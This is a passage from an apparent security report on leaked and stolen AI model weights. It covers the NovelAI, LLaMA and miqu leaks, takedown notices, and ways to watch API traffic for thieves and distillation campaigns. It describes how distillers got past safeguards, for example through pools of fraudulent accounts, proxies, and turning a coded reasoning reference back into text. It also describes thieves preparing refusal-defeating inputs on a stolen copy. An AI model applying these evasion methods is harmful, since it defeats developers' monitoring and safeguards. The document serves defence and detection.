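The earliest of these cases is the most like a theft. In October 2022, an intruder stole source code and image models from Anlatan, the company behind the NovelAI service, and the files spread through torrents and the anonymous forum 4chan. Anlatan (2022) complained to GitHub on November 30 about a repository that linked to the leaked software and contained some of the company's own code. The company listed 23 copies of the repository and said it had caught the repository's owner distributing its model once before.

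Other people apparently reused the weights. NovelAI had built its image model on Stable Diffusion, a public model, so anyone could average the stolen weights with those of other Stable Diffusion variants. An anonymous account called crackedNovelailLEAKmodel alleged on Hugging Face that the leaked weights were part of popular image models such as Anything v4. A weight comparison could test that allegation.

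Anlatan also complained to Hugging Face in November 2022, but not every copy was removed. The user SurpassHR posted a 4.27-gigabyte file in *ModelBackup*, described as "NovelAI Leak", and Hugging Face still listed it about two years later. The hub's scanner had marked the file "Safe" because it contained no malware.

The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked a few months after NovelAI's. Meta announced the model on February 24, 2023, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. On March 3, someone shared a torrent of the files on 4chan. A user then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page. On March 6, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies, and Hugging Face complied.

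Two weeks later, Meta asked GitHub to remove a script that downloaded the weights. Its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) named one repository and stated that most copies of it also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to the repository's whole network of copies, 403 repositories in all.

By then Meta could not contain the model. Volunteers had written software that ran a compressed version on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had cheaply trained the smallest version to follow instructions. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, with a licence that allowed many commercial uses. It is unclear whether the leak influenced that decision. Releasing the weights ended the problem of unauthorised copies for later versions, but a developer that keeps its weights private because the model is dangerous cannot do the same.

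In the third case, Mistral hardly fought the leak. Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. The first clue to its origin was the prompt format given on the model's page, which matched that of Mistral's models (relayed in Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance*). Users then tested the model and found that it performed about as well as Mistral's best models, or better.

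On January 31, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" (quoted in TechBriefly, 2024). He described the files as a compressed and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later compared the weights and found the same link to Llama 2.

Mensch did not explain how the watermark worked or say whether it had identified the customer. The watermark could have done so if Mistral had marked each customer's copy differently. On the model's page, Mensch suggested that the uploader consider giving credit, and he did not publicly demand removal. *Takedown notices*, Hugging Face's public register, includes notices from NovelAI and Meta but lists none from Mistral up to July 2024. Mistral's response was reasonable for the leak of an old model with little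 potential for harm.

The table compares these leaks with an invented frontier theft. The download times assume a fast home connection of 100 megabits per second.

| Leak | Size | Time to download | What can run it | Who first had the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI image model | 4.27 GB | 6 minutes | A gaming computer | An intruder, who published it |
| Largest LLaMA model | About 130 GB | 3 hours | Two large AI chips | Unknown |
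| miqu | About 35 GB at half a byte per weight | 47 minutes | Two gaming chips | A customer's employee |
| Frontier model | 2,000 GB | 44 hours | Two servers with eight chips each | Possibly a state |

None of the three models could find and exploit serious software flaws on its own, which the frontier models of 2026 can do. NovelAI's model generated images. LLaMA was competitive with some of the best language models of early 2023, but Meta had not trained it to follow instructions. Miqu came close to GPT-4 on at least one benchmark. In all three cases, someone soon published the files, which a spy service would have little reason to do.

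### What removal can achieve

Removal may work better against a leaked frontier model than it did against LLaMA, at least at first. If a hub disables a 2-terabyte upload within a day, most people with home connections will not have finished downloading it. Companies and universities with faster connections will, but there are fewer of them, and the hub's records may show who they are. This advantage shrinks once someone posts a compressed version, and disappears if someone distils the model into one small enough to run on a laptop.

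When requesting removals, the developer can also record how the model spreads, including when each copy appeared, how often people downloaded it and whether someone had altered it. Defenders need to know about any version modified to remove its refusals, even if it stays online for only an hour. Download counts are an imprecise measure of how many people have the model, because one person can download a file several times or share it with a whole company.

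Overly broad takedown requests can hurt people who did nothing wrong. In 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reports that Anthropic's notice to GitHub targeted one repository and nearly 100 copies, but GitHub removed about 8,100 repositories, many of them legitimate. Anthropic then asked GitHub to limit the removal to the 96 copies it had listed. A developer can avoid this by listing every address and not claiming that "most" copies infringe.

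The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that one programmer used AI to translate the leaked code into other languages so that it stayed available. The nearest equivalent for weights is distillation, which is much harder than translating code.

A developer can do little to remove copies shared by torrent. Everyone who downloads a torrent can also share pieces of it with others, so the files remain available as long as enough people keep sharing them. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises links to open models that "can never be taken down". A developer can ask websites and search engines to remove the links, which stops some casual users, but anyone who still has a link can use it.

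The developer can at least identify and monitor a torrent. A typical torrent includes a short description listing the files and a hash of each piece, so the developer can split its own files the same way and compare the hashes without downloading the model. It can then join the torrent and record the network addresses of the people sharing it. This gives a rough idea of how far the model has spread, although many people will hide their addresses. The developer can't see copies that people keep on their own machines or pass on by hand.

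### Whether copyright covers weights

The DMCA procedure assumes that the developer owns a copyright in the weights, which is doubtful. American copyright protects creative work by humans, but a training program sets the weights automatically. After Meta's takedown, somebody drafted a counter-notice for other users to send, arguing that LLaMA's weights were a functional product of mathematics and therefore not covered by copyright. Developers can reply that people chose the data, the architecture and the training methods, but a court might not be persuaded, because choosing how to produce something is different from writing it.

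The developer's uncertain legal claim is less of an obstacle to a first removal than to keeping the files offline. Hugging Face complied with Meta's request, and a hub has little to gain from defending an anonymous thief's upload. But if the uploader files a counter-notice, the developer has to go to court to keep the files offline. Few thieves would file one, because they would have to identify themselves, but an activist who believes that models should be free might welcome the lawsuit.

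The developer can strengthen its takedown notice by also naming material in the upload that copyright more clearly covers, such as software and documentation. Anlatan did this when it pointed to its own code in the GitHub repository. The developer can also cite trade secret law, and GitHub bans content that infringes trade secrets. But trade secrets lose their protection when they become generally known, so the developer has to act fast. A court order against the hub would be stronger than any notice, though it takes longer to get.

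### Whether a takedown confirms the leak

A takedown request can also confirm to the public that a leak is genuine. Hugging Face posted a public notice, *Legal issue(s)*, on one of the LLaMA repositories, saying that Meta had called the upload an unauthorised distribution and inviting both sides to discuss it publicly. The uploader replied with links to two more repositories for the model. Readers then had Meta's complaint as evidence that the files were genuine, and links to other places to look for them.

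A developer can reduce the risk that a removal reveals which uploads are real copies by privately asking the hub to delay publishing the takedown notice. The developer could also request the removal of every upload that uses its model's name, including fakes. It would have to rely on trademark or impersonation rules for the fakes, because Hugging Face requires complainants to confirm that their claims are true.

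Staying silent to avoid confirming a leak is rarely worthwhile for a frontier model. Users tested miqu within days and guessed its origin before Mistral confirmed anything. A much more capable model would attract even more attention, and people could keep downloading it for as long as it stayed online. Waiting a few hours might be reasonable if an upload is obscure and investigators are close to identifying the uploader. Otherwise, the developer should request removal as soon as it has a checksum match or a clear result from the weight comparison.

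### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no public copies is better evidence about who has the weights than about whether the danger has passed. Suppose the developer thinks an activist and a foreign intelligence service are equally likely to be the thief. An activist would have an 80% chance of publishing the weights within a month, the service would have a 3% chance of letting them leak in that time, and the search would find any public copy. If the search has found nothing after a month, the probability that the service has the weights rises from 50% to 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.20), or about 83%. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones would also raise that probability.

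Even if a search finds no copies, the developer should not soften its warnings to governments. A state can run the model on its own servers, leaving no upload, torrent or public service for anyone to find. If the state uses the model for hacking, the first outside evidence may be an attack, and the victim will probably see only the commands and programs that the model wrote.

Searching is still worth the small effort, because a state's copy can leak later and the developer would want to know on the first day. The developer can run the easy checks daily until open-weight models have caught up with the stolen one in the abilities that made it dangerous.

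## Watching API traffic for signs of the thief

Running stolen weights elsewhere sends no requests to the developer, so the developer's API logs don't show what the copy is doing. They can only record the thief's use of the developer's own service, and a careful thief may never use it. Watching the traffic is still worthwhile because the developer already has the logs and most of the software, but a lack of suspicious traffic is not evidence that the copy is idle.

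Nobody has publicly documented an intruder who stole a model and then went back to its developer's API. Defenders therefore have to infer what such an intruder would send, based on what the intruder would gain and how companies that copy models through APIs behave.

### What a thief might still send

White-box access helps a thief prepare inputs that defeat the model's refusals, and the thief may then try them on the live service. Searching for such inputs through the API normally produces many failed requests. In one distillation campaign described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory built a larger campaign from the ones that worked. A thief could do most of this searching on the stolen copy. The developer would then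 see few failures before an attack worked, though probably some, since the thief still has to get past the service's classifiers.

People also share working attacks online, so an attack that succeeds early is only a reason to look more closely. The developer can try the attack on several models. If it works 95% of the time on the stolen version, 60% on the current one and 5% on competitors' models, somebody probably developed it on the stolen version. This is weak evidence of theft if customers had used that version for months, because they could have refined the attack through the API. If the developer never released that version, the only suspects are staff, invited testers and the thief.

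A thief might also put the same questions to the live model and the copy, to check that compression has not damaged the copy or to find out which version it is. The developer would see short prompts repeated many times, or requests for the probability of each token. But customers send similar traffic when checking that a service runs the model it advertises.

Once the developer releases a better model, the thief may want to fine-tune the stolen one on the new model's answers. This would look like any other distillation campaign, except that the thief gains most from tasks where the new model beats the stolen one. The developer can run both models on a sample of an account's requests to see whether the account concentrates on those tasks. Many honest customers do too, because they pay for the new model to get better results on those tasks.

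A hostile group that stops using the service may have switched to the stolen copy, but it could have left for many other reasons. In two cases, dangerous requests disappeared from Anthropic's logs without any theft. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, gave up on extracting hacking abilities from Fable 5 because the safeguards spoiled its results, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Anthropic also describes a platform for life scientists that sent biology questions to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Its developers wrote an automatic test that failed if such a question reached Claude.

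If a group goes quiet on the API, that is only weak evidence that it has the stolen model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a group has the model, and that its chance of going quiet this month is 50% if it has the model and 30% if it doesn't. If the group then goes quiet, the probability that it has the model rises from 10% to only about 16%.

### What distillation campaigns look like

Distillation campaigns are the best-documented example of traffic similar to what a thief might send. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the laboratories used proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation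 traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

The three campaigns left different signs. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent matching requests at coordinated times, and the request metadata led to particular researchers. Moonshot used several types of account, which hid the connection between them, but the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

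The content of a single request is rarely enough to identify suspicious use. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any business might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories. The exchange counts cover different periods, so they do not rank the laboratories.

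| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Route to Claude or its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Two main pools of accounts, one with nearly 5,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | A proxy network of 5,380 accounts |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Requests relayed from its own customers |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 accounts in rotation during one ten-day period |
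| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 accounts |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Transcripts bought from data vendors |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | A proxy service run through a shell company |

Spreading the requests over many accounts hides them well. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged about six requests a day, fewer than many ordinary users send. At Alibaba's peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 each, which is easier to notice.

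Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked and blocked requests it was confident belonged to a campaign. When it banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, however, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic also summarised Claude's reasoning to make its answers less useful for training. But Claude's API returned a coded reference to the full reasoning, and Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text.

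The NSA, CISA and FBI published the US government's own account on September 8, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies: StepFun and five that were also on Anthropic's list. According to the agencies, the companies also copied OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models, switched routes automatically when blocked, and checked the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures.

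### How far to trust the accusations

Almost everything public about these campaigns comes from the companies and government making the accusations, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs. That Anthropic and the agencies agree supports the accusations somewhat, although the agencies probably relied partly on Anthropic's evidence.

Some details of the advisory look careless. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025. They also state that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they present this as an inference and offer no direct evidence of state direction.

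The claim about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, is more doubtful than the claim that Moonshot used fake accounts. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence and that some credited the model's technical innovations. The agencies later wrote that Moonshot had trained K3 on significant amounts of data from Fable 5. But customers had access to Fable 5 for a total of less than three weeks before K3's release, because Anthropic withdrew it for part of June. Moonshot could have used the data in the last stage of training, but Fable 5 cannot explain most of K3's development.

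The accused companies have said little. None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. According to a news story on Euronext's site, Anthropic told two US senators in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

In July, China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied the accusations and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's introduction to its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry called the September advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It is right that distillation is common,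 and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that companies distil other AI systems in legitimate work, but this doesn't answer the accusation about false identities and stolen payment cards.

Even if every accusation is true, the laboratories imitated Claude without stealing its weights, and they depended on access that Anthropic could interrupt. A detector that works well against distillers may miss a weight thief, because a distillation campaign needs thousands of answers, while a thief testing prepared inputs may send only fifty requests.

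### From signals to groups of accounts

Detection starts with automatic signals of four kinds:

- **Content:** repetitive prompts, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and inputs like those the developer found when it attacked its own copy.
- **Timing:** accounts that start and stop together, or that reach their maximum use as soon as somebody opens them.
- **Payment:** shared cards, similar registration details, or far more use than a subscription normally covers.
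- **Network:** shared addresses and proxies, and above all any server that the intruder used during the theft.

Most of these signs are weak evidence on their own. Proxy use, for example, is common among people who pose no threat. Okta, which sells login software, found grey-market sellers offering access to AI models at 70–90% below subscription prices. Their customers want a discount, some anonymity, or a model they cannot buy where they live. An API account connecting from a server that received the stolen weights is much more suspicious, though hackers often run their attacks through other people's machines.

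The next step is to group accounts. The software links two accounts when they share something, and the link is stronger when fewer accounts share it. Two accounts with the same payment card get a strong link, but two that share a proxy with 50,000 other people get a very weak one. Accounts joined by several strong links form a group. If the software accepts weak links, it can put thousands of unrelated users in one group.

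A group of linked accounts may serve more than one organisation. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same proxy networks served several companies. Anthropic also found one account that a reseller had shared among more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom spent about an hour writing a grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. Investigators therefore need to separate the conversations within an account by customer, as well as link accounts to each other.

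Traffic sent with a stolen API key comes from an honest customer's account. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Grouping accounts by payment details would have led to the key's owner. A sudden change in what an account does, or where it connects from, is a better clue.

Staff should then review the most suspicious groups. They can begin with registration, payment and network data, and read a small sample of conversations only if suspicion remains. They should look for an innocent explanation, such as a company processing thousands of similar documents or a researcher running a benchmark. A second reviewer should check the evidence before the developer attributes a group to a thief or a foreign government.

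### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, 100 of them hostile. Its detector catches 90% of hostile accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It finds 90 hostile accounts and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only one flagged account in 112 is hostile. Reviewing every flagged account for 20 minutes would take one person about 84 working weeks.

A second signal helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose it catches 80% of hostile accounts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. If the developer reviews only accounts that trigger both signals, it will review 0.8 × 90 = 72 hostile accounts and 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 innocent ones. The review now takes about 57 hours, and 42% of the flagged accounts are hostile, but the developer misses 18 hostile accounts that the first signal had caught.

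In practice, signals are rarely independent. If the first looks for repetitive prompts and the second for proxies, an innocent customer of a reseller's app may trigger both. If 30% of the first signal's false alarms also trigger the second, about 3,000 innocent accounts remain flagged, and only one flagged account in 43 is hostile. Developers should measure this overlap on past traffic and choose signals, such as prompt content and payment records, that fail for different reasons.

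Grouping accounts can improve the results even with the first detector alone. If the 100 hostile accounts form one group, the detector flags about 90 of them. An innocent group of 100 accounts would have 0.1 flagged accounts on average, and about a 7 in 100 million chance of having five or more. If the developer investigated only groups with at least five flagged accounts, it would expect almost no false alarms even among 100,000 innocent groups. This again assumes that innocent accounts are flagged independently of each other, but a hundred employees who all use their company's prompt template could trigger the detector together.

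Grouping accounts does not help against a thief who uses only one. The two independent signals would have a 72% chance of flagging that account, but they would also flag 100 innocent ones. The developer needs a sign that is much rarer among innocent accounts, such as a match with a server used in the theft or an input that works unusually well on an unreleased version of the model. A sign that appears in only one innocent account in a million would produce about ten false alarms, few enough to examine by hand.

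### Banning, watching or weakening the answers

The developer should block dangerous answers as soon as it finds them. Whether to ban the account immediately is harder to decide, because a ban reveals to the thief which input the developer noticed. If police or intelligence agencies are trying to trace the account, the developer can keep answering its harmless requests for a few days while blocking the rest. Otherwise, it should ban the whole group of accounts at once so that the thief has no time to change how the remaining ones are used.

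Bans mostly just delay the people behind the accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life-science platform in May 2026, and the platform's operator returned within days. Identity checks are useful in doubtful cases because an honest customer can pass one and keep using the service. Anthropic bans accounts whose holders fail to verify their identity when asked, but a state can supply convincing documents.

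The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training material. SecureWorld describes giving shallower reasoning, different correct routes to an answer and changes of style, all without telling the account holder. This could slow a thief who wants to update the stolen copy using a newer model's answers. It would probably fail if the live model is the one the thief stole, because the thief could notice the changes by comparing its answers with the copy's.

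Secretly weakening answers is also unfair to customers flagged by mistake, who won't know to appeal. With only the first detector in the example, about 10,000 innocent customers would get worse answers. The developer should weaken answers only for groups that staff have reviewed, and set a date to revisit each decision.

### Evidence from outside the API

Cloud companies can fill some gaps in the developer's logs. Many customers reach a model through a cloud platform, and the distillers spread their traffic across these platforms as well as Anthropic's own API. Companies that compare their records may recognise that accounts which looked unremarkable to each of them belong to one group. Anthropic says industry partners confirmed some of its February attributions because they had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

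Cloud records may also help locate the copy. They are good evidence that somebody rented certain servers on certain dates, but weaker evidence of who, since customers can register through shell companies. They usually show little about which model the customer is running. A customer who rents two eight-chip servers and uploads two terabytes could be using the stolen weights or a large open-weight model. A transfer from a server the intruder used is much stronger evidence, and could justify a court order to examine the machines.

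Attack tools are even less reliable evidence. A program recovered from a victim's network may contain variable names, comments or mistakes typical of a certain model. But the attacker could have written it through the ordinary API, with a stolen API key, or with another model trained on the first one's answers. Rewriting the program may also remove these traits. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic tracked used AI agents to rewrite its malware automatically whenever a security product detected it.

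What a model calls itself is especially poor evidence. When Moonshot's Kimi called itself Claude, some people took this as a sign of distillation. A commentary on China-US Focus includes Claude's own explanation that the user's settings or prompt were probably responsible. A model could also pick up the name from web pages full of Claude's answers in its training data. According to Anthropic's September findings, Moonshot was forwarding some customers' requests to Claude, so a simpler possibility is that people who saw Kimi do this were actually talking to Claude.

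The developer can learn more from a recovered tool by searching its own API logs for the same code. A match shows that the attacker used the API and gives investigators an account to trace. Finding no match is weak evidence of a stolen copy, since the logs may have expired or the attacker may have edited the code. The evidence is stronger when the tool has strong traits of a model that has never been available to customers.

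### How long to keep customers' data

This monitoring depends on records that many customers would prefer the developer to delete. Some business customers pay for zero data retention, under which the developer does not store their requests or the model's answers. The life-science platform used such a service to hide its users' requests, including one for help with a proposal to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic argues that providers cannot offer advanced biology abilities safely without retaining some data.

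Closer inspection also intrudes on people's privacy. Anthropic's investigation turned up names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords, because Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi had passed on their customers' conversations. One user had loaded surveillance video of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Most of these people had probably never agreed to let Anthropic see their data. In another search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

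False alarms are therefore a privacy problem as well as a waste of staff time. If reviewers read 20 conversations from each flagged account, the first detector in the example would expose about 200,000 conversations belonging to innocent customers. Requiring two independent signals cuts that to 2,000.

Retaining conversations for longer also gives the next intruder more to steal, and an intruder has just shown that the company's network is vulnerable. A developer that keeps conversations for a year instead of 30 days has about twelve times as many stored at any time.

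A reasonable compromise is to keep account, payment, timing and network records for perhaps a year, and the text of conversations for about 30 days. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns mainly from request metadata and network evidence, so the records kept for a year would preserve much of what investigators need. Those records are still sensitive because they can reveal when and where someone works, so the developer should restrict who can search them.

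On the day it confirms a theft, the developer should stop automatically deleting conversations from accounts that already look suspicious, without extending retention for everyone. It should log every staff search and set an end date for the exception. Customers with a good reason for zero retention, such as hospitals, could keep it if they verify their identity and accept automatic screening that stores only its warnings. An attacker who gets into a hospital's account could still hide there, but that risk doesn't justify storing every patient's conversation.
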